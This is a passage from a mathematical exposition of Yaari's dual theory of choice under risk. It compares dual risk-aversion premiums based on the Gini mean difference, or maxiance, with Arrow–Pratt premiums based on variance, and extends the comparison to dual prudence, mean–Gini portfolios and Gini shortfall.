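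They compare a risk-neutral person with someone whose weighting function is f(q) = q(1 − q) up to ½ and 3(q − ½)² + ¼ above it. Because f(q) never exceeds q, she is the more risk-averse of the two by Yaari's 1969 definition. The two people choose between gambles that pay nothing with probability ½ and otherwise one of four equally likely amounts. The amounts are 0.5, 2, 3 or 4.5 in the first gamble and 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 or 4.1 in the second. The first is more spread out and has the lower mean, 1.25 against 1.30, so the risk-neutral person rejects it. The person who is more risk-averse by Yaari's definition values the first at 0.83 and the second at 0.81, so she takes the first. Her index is negative everywhere above the median, where all four amounts lie.

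The person gives up the premium ρ only in the middle outcome. If she instead paid a sure sum in advance to exchange A for B with x = 0, it would be about −ε² h″(p₀), without the division by h′. This can change which of two people pays more. Near the top of the ranking, at p₀ = 0.9 and with ε = 0.05, the person with k = 3 would give up 0.46 in the middle outcome and the person with k = 2 would give up 0.25. In sure money the first would pay 0.0015 and the second 0.005, although the first has twice the index at every position.

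Ross had found a similar weakness in the Arrow–Pratt ordering when people pay to exchange one risk for a lesser one. In the dual theory, the appropriate measure for comparing sure payments is −h″, which equals 6(1 − p) for k = 3 and 2 for k = 2. The person with k = 3 therefore pays more to avoid narrow spreads at positions below ⅔ and less to avoid those above it.

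## Maxiance and the Gini mean difference in place of variance

The Arrow–Pratt formula multiplies a person's index by half the variance of the risk. The dual premium grows in proportion to the stake, so the dual index needs a measure of dispersion that does the same. Eeckhoudt and Laeven use one they named the maxiance.

### The larger of two draws

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the same gamble. The maxiance is the expected value of the larger draw minus the mean:

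M(X) = E[max(X, X′)] − E[X].

For a fair bet of ±1, the larger of two independent draws is 1 unless both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected value of the larger draw is therefore ¾ − ¼ = ½, and the mean of the bet is 0, so the maxiance is ½. The maxiance of a sure amount is zero because the two draws are always equal.

The Gini mean difference, GMD(X) = E|X − X′|, which goes back to work that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912, is exactly twice the maxiance. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

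max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

Putting X and X′ in place of a and b and taking expected values gives E[max(X, X′)] = E[X] + ½ E|X − X′|, so

M(X) = ½ GMD(X).

For the fair bet of ±1, the Gini mean difference is therefore 1.

The smaller and larger draws add up to X + X′, so on average the smaller one lies as far below the mean as the larger one lies above it. The expected smaller draw is therefore E[X] − M(X). A person with f(p) = p² values a gamble at this number, so she would give up M(X) of the mean to remove all the risk.

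The variance, Var(X) = ½ E[(X − X′)²], is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws of X, while the maxiance is half the expected absolute difference.

Mohammed (2026), in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?*, collects several other ways to write the Gini mean difference. One uses the distribution function. An amount x lies between the two draws with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), and the distance between the draws is the total length of the amounts between them. Therefore

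GMD(X) = 2 ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx, and M(X) = ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx.

For the fair bet, F is ½ over an interval of length 2, which again gives a maxiance of ½.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven prefer a form that shows the symmetry with the variance. With m for the mean,

Var(X) = ∫ (x − m)² dF(x), and M(X) = ∫ (x − m) d(F(x)²).

The maxiance uses squared cumulative probabilities where the variance uses squared monetary deviations from the mean. If two outcomes are drawn independently from F, F(x)² is the probability that both are at most x, so F² is the distribution function of the larger one.

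The form that matters most for the premium uses ranks. Let R be the position of an outcome in the ranking from worst to best, so that R is uniform between 0 and 1 and the payoff is F⁻¹(R). Then

GMD(X) = 4 Cov(X, R).

The variance is the covariance of the payoff with itself, and the Gini mean difference is four times the covariance of the payoff with its rank. For n equally likely payoffs x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, this becomes

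M = (1/n²) × Σ (2i − 1 − n) xᵢ.

With four payoffs, for example, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, all divided by 16.

Dividing the maxiance by the mean gives the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Economists normally define it as GMD/(2 × mean), which is equivalent. For four people who earn 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100, the maxiance is (−2,400 − 900 + 1,000 + 3,300)/16 = 62.5 and the mean is 950, so the Gini coefficient is about 0.066. If we pick one of them at random twice, the higher of the two incomes is on average 6.6% above the mean.

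Maxiances also add up in a different way from variances. By the triangle inequality,

M(X + Z) ≤ M(X) + M(Z)

for any two gambles. The two sides are equal if X and Z are comonotonic, because X and Z then never move in opposite directions between one draw and the next. Variances add up for uncorrelated risks, and maxiances for risks that rise and fall together. Doubling a bet, the simplest comonotonic sum, doubles its maxiance and quadruples its variance.

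### The premium for a risk with many outcomes

The derivation of the dual index compared a middle outcome with a two-point spread around it. Eeckhoudt and Laeven extend this derivation to any zero-mean risk small enough not to change the ranking of the other outcomes.

Suppose a person gets the middle outcome with probability Pr, and it occupies the positions from p₀ − Pr/2 to p₀ + Pr/2. Replace it with a risk with n equally likely payoffs x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ that sum to zero. Neighbouring payoffs may be equal, so this also covers payoffs with different probabilities. The premium ρ is again what she would give up in the middle outcome to avoid the risk.

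Each payoff occupies a slice of positions of width d = Pr/n. Let wᵢ be the weight that h gives to the i-th slice. Everything outside the band is the same with and without the risk, so it cancels, and she is indifferent when

ρ × (w₁ + … + wₙ) = −(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

To second order around p₀, the weights are

wᵢ ≈ d h′(p₀) + ½ d² (2i − 1 − n) h″(p₀).

The first term is the same for every payoff, and the payoffs add up to zero, so it drops out of the right-hand side. The second term contains the multipliers from the formula for the maxiance. Since d²n² = Pr²,

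w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≈ ½ × Pr² × M × h″(p₀),

where M is the maxiance of the risk once she faces it. The weights add up to about Pr × h′(p₀). Dividing gives

ρ ≈ ½ × Pr × M × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)) = ¼ × Pr × GMD × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)).

For h(p) = 2p − p² and a ±1 spread around the median with Pr = 0.1, the Gini mean difference is 1 and the index is 2. The premium is therefore ¼ × 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.05, which matches the result of the two-outcome derivation.

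Within a narrow band, the weight on a payoff falls along a nearly straight line as its rank rises, so the value she loses is proportional to the covariance of payoff and rank, and hence to the Gini mean difference. Under expected utility, the utility of an extra dollar falls along a nearly straight line as the amount rises, so the loss is proportional to the covariance of the payoff with itself, which is the variance.

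### Conditional and unconditional maxiance

Eeckhoudt and Laeven write the formula as

ρ ≈ m̄/(2Pr) × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)),

where m̄ is the "unconditional" maxiance of the risk. It is easy to compute m̄ wrongly. For a risk that pays ±1 with probability ε each, m̄ is 2ε², which is Pr² times the conditional maxiance of ½. With ε = 0.05, it is 0.005. The premium is then 0.005/0.2 × 2 = 0.05 again.

The maxiance in the premium formula is calculated using only the small probability mass that carries the loss and the gain. On that mass F rises from 0 to ε at −1 and from ε to 2ε at 1, so F² rises by ε² and then by 3ε², and the maxiance is the difference, 2ε², or 0.005 when ε = 0.05. Treating the risk as a complete gamble that pays −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 gives a maxiance of 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.095 by the integral form, which is nineteen times too large. The formula would then give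 a premium of 0.95, nearly the whole stake. The error arises because the zeros separate the loss from the gain in the ranking, putting the loss at the very bottom and the gain at the very top, whereas in the spread that defines the premium they are next to each other on either side of p₀.

A person with h(p) = 2p − p² who starts with a sure amount of money would pay 0.095 in advance to avoid a risk that pays −1, 0 or 1 with these probabilities.

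The same mistake does not affect the variance, because padding a zero-mean risk with zeros leaves its expected square at 2ε. The expected square is linear in probability, which is also why Pr drops out of the Arrow–Pratt premium. If a person faces a risk only with probability Pr and would give up money only in that event, then under the independence axiom she can ignore what happens in all other events.

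| | Arrow–Pratt formula | Dual formula |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, given up only if the risk would occur | ½ × Var × (−U″(w)/U′(w)) | ½ × Pr × M × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)) |
| Dispersion in terms of two draws | ½ E[(X − X′)²] | ½ E\|X − X′\| |
| Unit of dispersion | dollars squared | dollars |
| Unit of the index | one over dollars | none |
| Place where the index applies | wealth w | position p₀ |
| Effect of doubling the payoffs | premium × 4 | premium × 2 |
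| Effect of doubling Pr | none | premium × 2 |

Var and M in the table both describe the risk once the person faces it.

### Quadratic weighting functions

Under expected utility with a quadratic U, the value of a gamble depends only on its mean and variance, with no approximation. For example, if U(x) = x − bx², expected utility is E[X] − b(E[X])² − b Var(X).

In the dual theory a quadratic h generates the Gini mean difference. Let

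h(p) = (1 + c)p − cp², with c between 0 and 1.

Since V(X) = ∫ x dh(F(x)), the first term of h contributes (1 + c) times the mean, and the second contributes −c times ∫ x d(F(x)²), the expected larger draw. Therefore

V(X) = (1 + c) E[X] − c E[max(X, X′)] = E[X] − c M(X) = E[X] − (c/2) GMD(X).

This holds for every gamble, large or small. The function h(p) = 2p − p² is the case c = 1. For a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and the maxiance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000 = 9.9, so such a person would pay up to 10 + 9.9 = 19.90 for insurance.

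The local formula for ρ is also exact for a quadratic h, whatever the size of the band, whereas the Arrow–Pratt formula is only approximate for a quadratic U, because utility evaluated at wealth minus the premium contains a term in the square of the premium.

A quadratic U also falls once x exceeds 1/(2b), so a rich enough person would rather have less money. A quadratic h avoids this problem if c does not exceed 1, because probabilities stop at 1. Mohammed states the same limit for insurers who charge the expected loss plus λ times the Gini mean difference. This price is a distortion premium with an increasing, concave distortion only if λ is between 0 and ½. With λ = 1, the insurer would charge 75 + 37.5 = 112.5 to cover a 75% chance of losing 100, more than the largest possible loss.

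### How accurate the formula is

Take h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³, which has an index of 4 at the median, and a ±1 spread centred there. The formula gives a premium equal to Pr. The exact premium works out as

ρ = Pr/(1 + Pr²/3).

| Probability Pr of facing the risk | Exact premium | Formula | Index inferred from the exact premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.1 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 3.69 |
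| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |

For this person the formula is about 0.3% too high when Pr is 0.1 and a third too high when she is certain to face the risk. The error also depends on position, because h′ changes quickly near the top of the ranking, so the band there must be narrow relative to its distance from the top. With p₀ = 0.9 and a band of 0.1, the formula gives 0.5 when the exact value is 0.46, the same error as with a band of 0.5 at the median.

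Reducing the stakes does not reduce the formula's relative error, because the exact premium and the formula's approximation are both proportional to the payoffs. Eeckhoudt and Laeven describe a small risk in the dual theory as one with a small maxiance, but small payoffs alone can make the maxiance small without making the formula accurate in relative terms. Similarly, Ewald's rare losses have a small variance, but this does not make the Arrow–Pratt formula accurate.

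The formula approximates a premium, and neither the premium nor the maxiance is itself a measure of risk aversion. To get the index from an observed premium, we have to divide by the dispersion term:

−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀) ≈ 4ρ/(Pr × GMD).

The last column of the table does this. An experimenter who asked the person about an ordinary coin flip, with Pr = 1, would infer an index of 3 instead of 4.

The formula also doesn't imply that everyone in the dual theory is indifferent between two risks with the same mean and the same Gini mean difference. Consider two fair bets:

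- C loses 1 with probability ⅓ and wins ½ with probability ⅔.
- D loses ½ with probability ⅔ and wins 1 with probability ⅓.

C and D are mirror images of each other, and both have a Gini mean difference of ⅔. A person with h(p) = 2p − p² would pay ⅓ to avoid either one. A person with h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³ would pay 0.56 to avoid C and 0.44 to avoid D. She minds C more because its loss is rarer and larger, and neither the index at one position nor the maxiance reflects this.

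### Higher dual moments

The m-th dual moment of a gamble is the expected value of the smallest of m independent draws from it, where m is a whole number. It comes from setting f(p) = p^m, just as ordinary moments such as E[X²] and E[X³] come from using powers of money as the utility function. C and D have the same first and second dual moments, 0 and −⅓, but their third dual moments are −0.56 and −0.44.

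Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017), in *Risk Apportionment*, use pairs of this kind to find out the sign of the third derivative of h. In terms of three equally likely payoffs, C is (−1, ½, ½) and D is (−½, −½, 1), so D adds ½, −1 and ½ to the payoffs of C. In general, they change three neighbouring payoffs with the same probability by δ, −2δ and δ, where δ is too small to alter the ranking. This moves the two worse payoffs towards each other and the two better ones apart. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on the three payoffs, the change in value is

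V(D) − V(C) = δ × (w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃).

The bracket is non-negative for every such triple exactly when h′ is convex, or h‴ ≥ 0 if h is smooth. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call a person dual prudent if she prefers D to C in every such pair. If she is also strongly risk-averse, she likes the contraction among the worse payoffs more than she dislikes the equal spread among the better ones.

Dual prudence does not require risk aversion. The index of Prelec's function falls as p rises, and a falling index implies h‴ > 0. A person with this function and α = 0.65 values C at −0.14 and D at 0.02, so she would turn down C and accept D, though both have a mean of zero.

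Repeating the construction extends it to higher orders. At the fourth order, D differs from C by δ, −3δ, 3δ and −δ on four neighbouring payoffs, and preferring D in every such pair is equivalent to h⁗ ≤ 0, which Eeckhoudt and colleagues call dual temperance. At order m, the two gambles share their first m − 1 dual moments, and the choice between them reveals the sign of the m-th derivative of h. The signs alternate for the functions 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is a whole number, and for those with a constant positive index, as they do for the derivatives of common utility functions.

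Related orderings compare gambles that differ in more complicated ways. *Inverse* stochastic dominance compares repeated integrals of the inverse distribution function, whereas ordinary stochastic dominance compares repeated integrals of F. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) establishes inequalities that the expected minimum of several draws must satisfy when one gamble dominates another in this inverse sense, at the third order and above. An earlier family of orders for losses counts a loss as less risky only if its mean is no higher, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Ordering higher risks in Yaari's dual theory* (2022) instead integrates the curve of average losses in the worst cases. The resulting orders represent people who care only about losses larger than expected.

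### Dual prudence and ordinary prudence

Under expected utility, prudence means U‴ ≥ 0, the condition under which uncertainty about future income makes people save more. Equivalently, a prudent person who must take on a zero-mean risk would rather have it attached to a good outcome than to a bad one. Expected utility and the dual theory agree up to the second order, on mean-preserving spreads, but differ at the third order.

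Eeckhoudt and colleagues start with a coin flip that pays 2 or 3 and a further risk that loses 2 with probability ⅓ and gains 1 with probability ⅔. Adding the risk to the 2 gives a gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/6 and 3 otherwise. Adding it to the 3 gives one that pays 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, ½ and ⅓. Both gambles have mean 2.5 and variance 1.25, so an expected-utility maximiser with a quadratic U is indifferent between them, and any with U‴ ≥ 0 likes the second at least as much. The Gini mean differences are 0.83 and 1.17, so a person with h(p) = 2p − p² values the first at 2.08 and the second at 1.92, and chooses the first. A person with h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³, who is dual prudent, also chooses the first.

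In the dual theory, anyone with a smooth, curved weighting function violates ordinary prudence in some choices. Third-order stochastic dominance ranks one gamble above another when every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing, concave U and U‴ ≥ 0 agrees. Wang and Wu (2024) report in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* that the 2020 version of Eeckhoudt and colleagues' article proves that the only smooth weighting function that always respects this ranking is f(p) = p, which values every gamble at its mean. Wang and Wu drop the assumption of smoothness and find one more family, in which f(p) = λp for every p below 1 and f(1) = 1. People with these functions value a gamble at λ times its mean plus (1 − λ) times its worst payoff.

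Conversely, people with dual prudence accept some risks that many prudent expected-utility maximisers would refuse. Suppose a share will be worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. Eeckhoudt and colleagues add a straddle, a pair of options that pays the distance between the share price and 4, bought for its expected payoff of 2. This changes the four outcomes by 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the holder ends up with 2, 2, 4 or 8, and the variance rises from 5 to 6. Everyone with h‴ ≥ 0 likes the change or is indifferent to it. It is worth 0.19 to the person with h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³ and nothing to the one with h(p) = 2p − p². An expected-utility maximiser with a quadratic U rejects it because it raises the variance.

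Eeckhoudt and colleagues also connect the sign of h‴ with effort to prevent losses. Consider someone who can spend money to make a loss of 100 less likely, and who would stop when its probability is ½. In the dual theory, cutting that probability by one percentage point is worth h′(½) to her, or 0.75 if h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³. Now add an independent coin flip that wins or loses 20, which she cannot avoid. The same cut is then worth

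h′(½) + 0.2 × [h′(¼) − 2h′(½) + h′(¾)] = 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.825,

so she spends more on prevention. For h(p) = 2p − p² the bracket is zero, and the coin flip makes no difference to her effort. With h‴ < 0 it would be negative, and she would spend less.

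## Gini mean difference and standard deviation compared

The dual premium formula uses the Gini mean difference where the Arrow–Pratt formula uses the variance. Since the variance is in squared dollars, it is more natural to compare the Gini mean difference with the standard deviation. The two are close for many common distributions.

| Risk | Standard deviation ÷ Gini mean difference |
|---|---|
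| Uniform | 0.866 |
| Normal | 0.886 |
| Laplace | 0.943 |
| Exponential | 1 |
| Pareto, tail index 2.5 | 1.79 |
| 1% chance of a fixed loss | 5.03 |

In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the probability of exceeding a large amount x falls roughly like x^(−α), so a lower index means a heavier tail. As α falls to 2, the ratio of the standard deviation to the Gini mean difference grows without limit. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, but the Gini mean difference is still finite because the mean is finite. With an index of 1.5 and a mean loss of 1,000, two independent losses differ by 1,500 on average.

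The uniform distribution has the lowest ratio of standard deviation to Gini mean difference of all risks. The Gini mean difference is four times the covariance between the payoff and its rank, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12, and the Gini mean difference is at most 4/√12 ≈ 1.155 times the standard deviation of the payoff. The Gini mean difference reaches this bound only when the payoff increases linearly with its rank, which happens only for a uniform risk.

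Suppose one insurer adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss, and another adds a multiple of the Gini mean difference. If the ratio between the two measures were constant, the insurers could choose multipliers that gave the same price for every loss. Because the ratio varies, multipliers that give the same price for normally distributed losses make the first insurer add about twice as much as the second for the Pareto loss in the table, and nearly six times as much for the 1% chance of a loss.

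The two measures can also rank risks differently. For an exponential risk with mean 1, both measures equal 1. A uniform risk over an interval of length 3.3 has a lower standard deviation, 0.95, but a higher Gini mean difference, 1.1.

### When the standard deviation is larger

Mohammed found an exact criterion in the gap between two independent draws, Y = |X − X′|. The Gini mean difference is E[Y], and the variance of X is ½E[Y²]. The standard deviation of X is therefore larger than its Gini mean difference when

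E[Y²] > 2 (E[Y])²,

or equivalently when the standard deviation of the gap is larger than its mean. The two are equal for an exponential variable, so the criterion is whether the gap varies more, relative to its mean, than an exponential variable does. For a uniform risk the gap's standard deviation is 0.71 times its mean, and for the Pareto risk with index 2.5 it is 2.3 times.

When X is exponential, so is the gap. If two light bulbs have independent lifetimes distributed like X, the gap is how long the second lasts after the first fails. The second bulb is as good as new at that point, so its remaining life is also distributed like X.

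Mohammed uses the hazard rate to tell which measure is larger for a given risk without calculating the difference between them. For a loss, the hazard rate at x is the chance that the loss stops at about x, given that it has reached x. If the hazard rate falls as x rises, the standard deviation is at least as large as the Gini mean difference. Many models of insurance claims, including the Pareto, have a falling hazard rate. If the hazard rate rises and the mirror-image condition holds at the lower end, the Gini mean difference is at least as large. Any density with a concave logarithm meets both conditions, including the uniform, the normal and the Gompertz model of human lifetimes. With one set of Gompertz parameters, the Gini mean difference, the average gap between two people's ages at death, is 15.3 years, and the standard deviation is 14.0 years.

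Both ends of the distribution matter. Mohammed constructs a risk on a bounded interval whose hazard rate rises throughout, but whose standard deviation (0.407) is still slightly larger than its Gini mean difference (0.402). The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the Gini mean difference to be larger. The Makeham mortality model, which adds a constant accident rate to the Gompertz model, violates them and still has the larger Gini mean difference.

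Differences between policyholders tend to make the standard deviation the larger of the two measures. For example, if each person's claims are exponential but the rates vary between people according to a gamma distribution, the claims of a randomly chosen person follow a Pareto distribution, which has a larger standard deviation than Gini mean difference. The order can reverse again in the tail. Mohammed mixes a normal risk of standard deviation ½, with weight ¾, and one of standard deviation 2, with weight ¼. Overall the standard deviation is 1.090 and the Gini mean difference 1.075, but among outcomes above any threshold higher than about 0.65 the Gini mean difference is larger. An insurer could therefore get a more cautious price from the standard deviation but a more cautious capital reserve from the Gini mean difference.

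### Two rules for choosing

The measures differ more when a person ranks lotteries by subtracting one of the measures from the mean. Consider a 10% chance of winning 10 and a 90% chance of winning nothing. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9, so the rule "mean minus 0.2 times variance" gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Receiving nothing for certain scores 0, so the rule ranks the lottery below receiving nothing, even though the lottery cannot lose money.

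For any multiplier k above zero, the mean minus k times the variance gives a chance p of winning x a negative score once x exceeds 1/(k(1 − p)), so a smaller multiplier only raises the prize at which the problem appears. Using the standard deviation instead also produces negative scores, but for rare prizes rather than large ones. With a multiplier of 0.2, a 3% chance of winning 10 scores 0.3 − 0.34 = −0.04.

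A 10% chance of 10 has a Gini mean difference of 1.8, so its mean minus half that difference is 0.1. In general, the mean minus λ times the Gini mean difference is the dual-theory value for the quadratic weighting function h(p) = (1 + 2λ)p − 2λp². For λ between 0 and ½, h is increasing and concave, so the rule describes a strongly risk-averse person. Above ½, the rule fails in the same way as the variance rule. With λ = 1, the free ticket again scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

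Within the permitted range, the rule respects first-order stochastic dominance, where one gamble has at least as high a chance as another of exceeding any given amount. It respects second-order dominance too, which also covers mean-preserving spreads. The mean minus half the Gini mean difference is the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws from the gamble, and for λ up to ½ the rule is a weighted average of that expected value and the mean. Improving a gamble's payoffs cannot lower either of these, so it cannot lower the rule's value.

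### Yitzhaki's condition and portfolios

Shlomo Yitzhaki proposed the mean–Gini approach in 1982. He wanted a rule as simple as choosing by mean and variance that would not recommend a dominated gamble. His condition is that gamble X can dominate gamble Y, by first-order or second-order stochastic dominance, only if X's mean and its mean minus half its Gini mean difference are both at least as high as Y's.

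Yitzhaki's condition can remove options that the usual practice keeps, which is to discard an option only if an alternative has both a higher mean and a lower dispersion. *Mean-Gini, Portfolio Theory and the Pricing of Risky Assets* (Shalit and Yitzhaki, 1982) compares a payoff spread uniformly between 0 and 1 with one spread uniformly between 2 and 4. The second has a higher mean and a higher dispersion, so the usual practice keeps both, whether dispersion is measured by the standard deviation or the Gini mean difference. Yet the worst payoff of the second is better than the best payoff of the first. The mean minus half the Gini mean difference is 0.33 for the first and 2.67 for the second, so Yitzhaki's condition removes the first.

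Passing the test shows that everyone who follows the mean–Gini rule with some λ between 0 and ½ prefers the same option. These people are a small part of the strongly risk-averse people in the dual theory, and passing does not prove dominance. For example, a 99% chance of 10 beats a sure 1 on both numbers, but someone who cares only about the worst outcome takes the sure 1.

Shalit and Yitzhaki carried the approach over to portfolios. If a portfolio holds shares aᵢ of assets with returns Xᵢ, and R is the rank of the portfolio's return, then

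GMD(portfolio) = 4 × [a₁ Cov(X₁, R) + … + aₙ Cov(Xₙ, R)].

For the variance, the portfolio's return takes the place of 4R. An asset therefore adds to the risk in so far as it pays well when the portfolio ranks high. Shalit and Yitzhaki then assumed that all investors minimise the Gini mean difference for a given mean return and can borrow and lend at a safe rate r. In equilibrium, an asset's expected return in excess of r is proportional to its covariance with the rank of the whole market's return:

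E[Xᵢ] − r = (E[X_m] − r) × Cov(Xᵢ, R_m)/Cov(X_m, R_m),

where X_m is the market's return and R_m its rank. The capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of expected returns, has the same equation with X_m in place of R_m. If returns are jointly normal, the two models coincide, because the ratio of the standard deviation to the Gini mean difference is then 0.886 for every portfolio.

Bey and Howe (1984) pointed out that Yitzhaki had developed the theory of his criteria without examining how they behave on actual data.

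### What variance does better

Variances are easier to combine across risks than Gini mean differences. If risks are independent, or just uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, whatever their distributions. The Gini mean difference has no such rule. If two independent risks each have a Gini mean difference of 1, that of their sum is 1.4 when both are uniform, 1.414 when both are normal and 1.5 when both are exponential. An insurer that pools a thousand independent policies can add up their variances, but needs the distribution of the total to find its Gini mean difference. When the variances are finite, that distribution can usually be approximated by a normal one.

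The variance of any mixture of two assets also follows from three numbers:

Var(aX + bY) = a² Var(X) + b² Var(Y) + 2ab Cov(X, Y).

With 100 assets, the variance of every possible portfolio can be calculated from the same 5,050 variances and covariances. In the Gini formula, the rank R is specific to one portfolio. Changing the shares can change the order of the outcomes, so the covariances must be recalculated. This suggests that efficient portfolios are harder to compute with the Gini mean difference than with the variance, contrary to what Shalit and Yitzhaki thought, although a computer can handle either with a modest number of past returns.

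Penalising variance also avoids all-or-nothing choices between a safe and a risky asset. Suppose the risky return is normal with a standard deviation of 20% and a mean five percentage points above the safe return. Someone who maximises the mean minus 1.25 times the variance puts half her money in the risky asset. Under the mean–Gini rule, she puts in everything if λ is below 0.22 and nothing if it is above. Every dual-theory preference leads to this kind of all-or-nothing choice.

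### Gini shortfall

The case for the Gini mean difference is stronger for large losses. Expected shortfall averages the losses in the worst share of cases but does not measure how much they vary. One proposal was to add a multiple of their standard deviation to expected shortfall. Furman, Wang and Zitikis (2017), in *Gini-type measures of risk and variability*, objected that insurance and financial losses often have a finite mean and an infinite variance. They also objected that the sum can be higher for a loss that is smaller in every case, and that it is not additive for comonotonic risks.

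Their Gini shortfall replaces the standard deviation with the Gini mean difference of two independent draws from the worst share:

Gini shortfall = expected shortfall + λ × GMD of the worst losses.

*Gini-type measures of risk and variability* and later work examine when such a measure is coherent, meaning that it never rises when every loss falls, rises by any sure amount added to the loss, scales with the losses, and is never larger for two risks combined than the sum of its values for each. According to *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022), Gini shortfall is coherent exactly when λ lies between 0 and ½, the same limit as before. At λ = ½ it is the expected value of the larger of two draws from the worst losses. The table shows this value for the worst 5% of three losses, each with a mean of 1,000.

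| Loss | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation of the worst 5% | Gini shortfall, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 2,000 | 1,950 | 29 | 1,967 |
| Exponential | 3,996 | 1,000 | 4,496 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 10,552 | infinite | 16,078 |

In the dual theory, Gini shortfall corresponds to a person who ignores everything outside her worst share s of outcomes. Expected shortfall weights all outcomes in that share equally, so its dual local index is zero there. Gini shortfall with λ = ½ uses weights that fall linearly to zero at the edge of the share, so its index at position p is 1/(s − p). For the worst 5%, the index is 20 at the very worst outcome and rises as p approaches s.

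*Extended Gini-type measures of risk and variability* (2017) extends the Gini mean difference with a parameter for the degree of risk aversion. The variability term is zero at the parameter's lowest value and equals the ordinary Gini mean difference when the parameter is 2. As the parameter grows, only the worst outcome counts in the limit. Shalit and Yitzhaki had already proposed such a family of measures for portfolios.

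### More than two draws

Comparing only two draws can hide differences at the extremes. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, define the n-th order Gini deviation as the expected range of n independent draws, divided by n:

GDₙ(X) = (1/n) × E[largest of n draws − smallest of n draws].

GDₙ, the expected range of n independent draws divided by n, equals the maxiance for n = 2 and also for n = 3, because the range of three numbers is half the sum of their three pairwise distances. The two measures differ from n = 4 on. For a fair bet of ±1, the range of four draws is 2 unless all four agree, which has probability 1/8, so GD₄ is 1.75/4 = 0.4375, while the maxiance is 0.5.

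Han and colleagues derive the family from four axioms: the measure is the expected value of some function of a fixed number of independent draws, X and −X have the same dispersion, the dispersion of a sum of comonotonic risks is the sum of their dispersions, and small changes in the payoffs change the measure only slightly. Every measure that satisfies all four is a weighted sum of the GDₙ. The variance satisfies the first two but is not additive for comonotonic risks.

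The mean minus GDₙ is again a dual-theory value, with

h′(p) = 1 − p^(n−1) + (1 − p)^(n−1).

For n = 10 the weights are almost equal in the middle of the ranking. Raising n from 2 to 10 lowers the dual local index at the median from 2 to 0.07 but raises it at the tenth percentile from 1.1 to 2.8. A person with n = 10 therefore hardly minds spreads among ordinary outcomes and strongly dislikes them among bad ones. By the second axiom, however, two zero-mean bets that are mirror images of each other are worth the same to her at every n, even if one has a rare large loss and the other a rare large gain.

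Han and colleagues used data on household wealth to show that higher-order Gini deviations can reveal differences the ordinary Gini coefficient misses. Since 2010 the ordinary Gini coefficients of China, Canada and the United Kingdom have been similar, although the richest 1% and the richest 10% hold larger shares of wealth in China. When GD₁₀ replaces GD₂ in the ratio to the mean, China is above the other two and closer to the United States.

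### Estimating from samples

Because the Gini mean difference is defined in terms of pairs, one can also estimate it simply by drawing pairs and averaging the distances. The usual alternative sorts the whole sample and treats it as the true distribution. The resulting estimate is too low on average, because it includes each observation's zero distance from itself. The shortfall is 10% with 10 observations and 0.1% with 1,000.

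Cao, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation*, use pairs to minimise risk when a computer model can produce random losses but nobody can write down their distribution. For a loss L, the mean plus λ × GMD is the expected value of

L₁ + 2λ × (L₁ − min(L₁, L₂)),

where L₁ and L₂ are two independent runs of the model. Averaging this over many pairs gives an unbiased estimate without any sorting. Gini shortfall also requires an estimate of the threshold where the worst losses begin, which the algorithm updates as it goes. Cao and colleagues prove that a distortion risk measure can be written exactly in this way, as the expected value of a function of finitely many draws and quantiles, if and only if its weighting function is made up of finitely many polynomial pieces. The quadratic h of the mean–Gini rule is the simplest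 case beyond the mean itself.

Cao and colleagues tested their method by minimising the risk of simulated systems with 10 or 20 adjustable settings. The random part of the loss followed either an exponential distribution or a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. They compared their method with one that approximates the risk measure from 100 quantiles, and repeated each test 40 times. Their method was faster, and its errors were smaller in every test that used the mean–Gini measure or Gini shortfall.

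These guarantees assume a finite variance, as does the large-sample normal approximation that Han and colleagues prove for the sorted-sample estimator. When the variance is infinite, the Gini mean difference still exists and the estimates still converge to it, but more slowly. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many observations when the variance is finite, and about eight times as many for a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1.5.

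## Rank-dependent utility and the two indices together

The Arrow–Pratt formula attributes all of a person's dislike of risk to the curvature of U, and the dual formula attributes all of it to the curvature of h. Rank-dependent utility allows for both by transforming the money and the cumulative probabilities. It values a gamble at

V(X) = ∫ U(x) dh(F(x)).

For payoffs x₁ < … < xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the weight on U(xᵢ) is

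h(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − h(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

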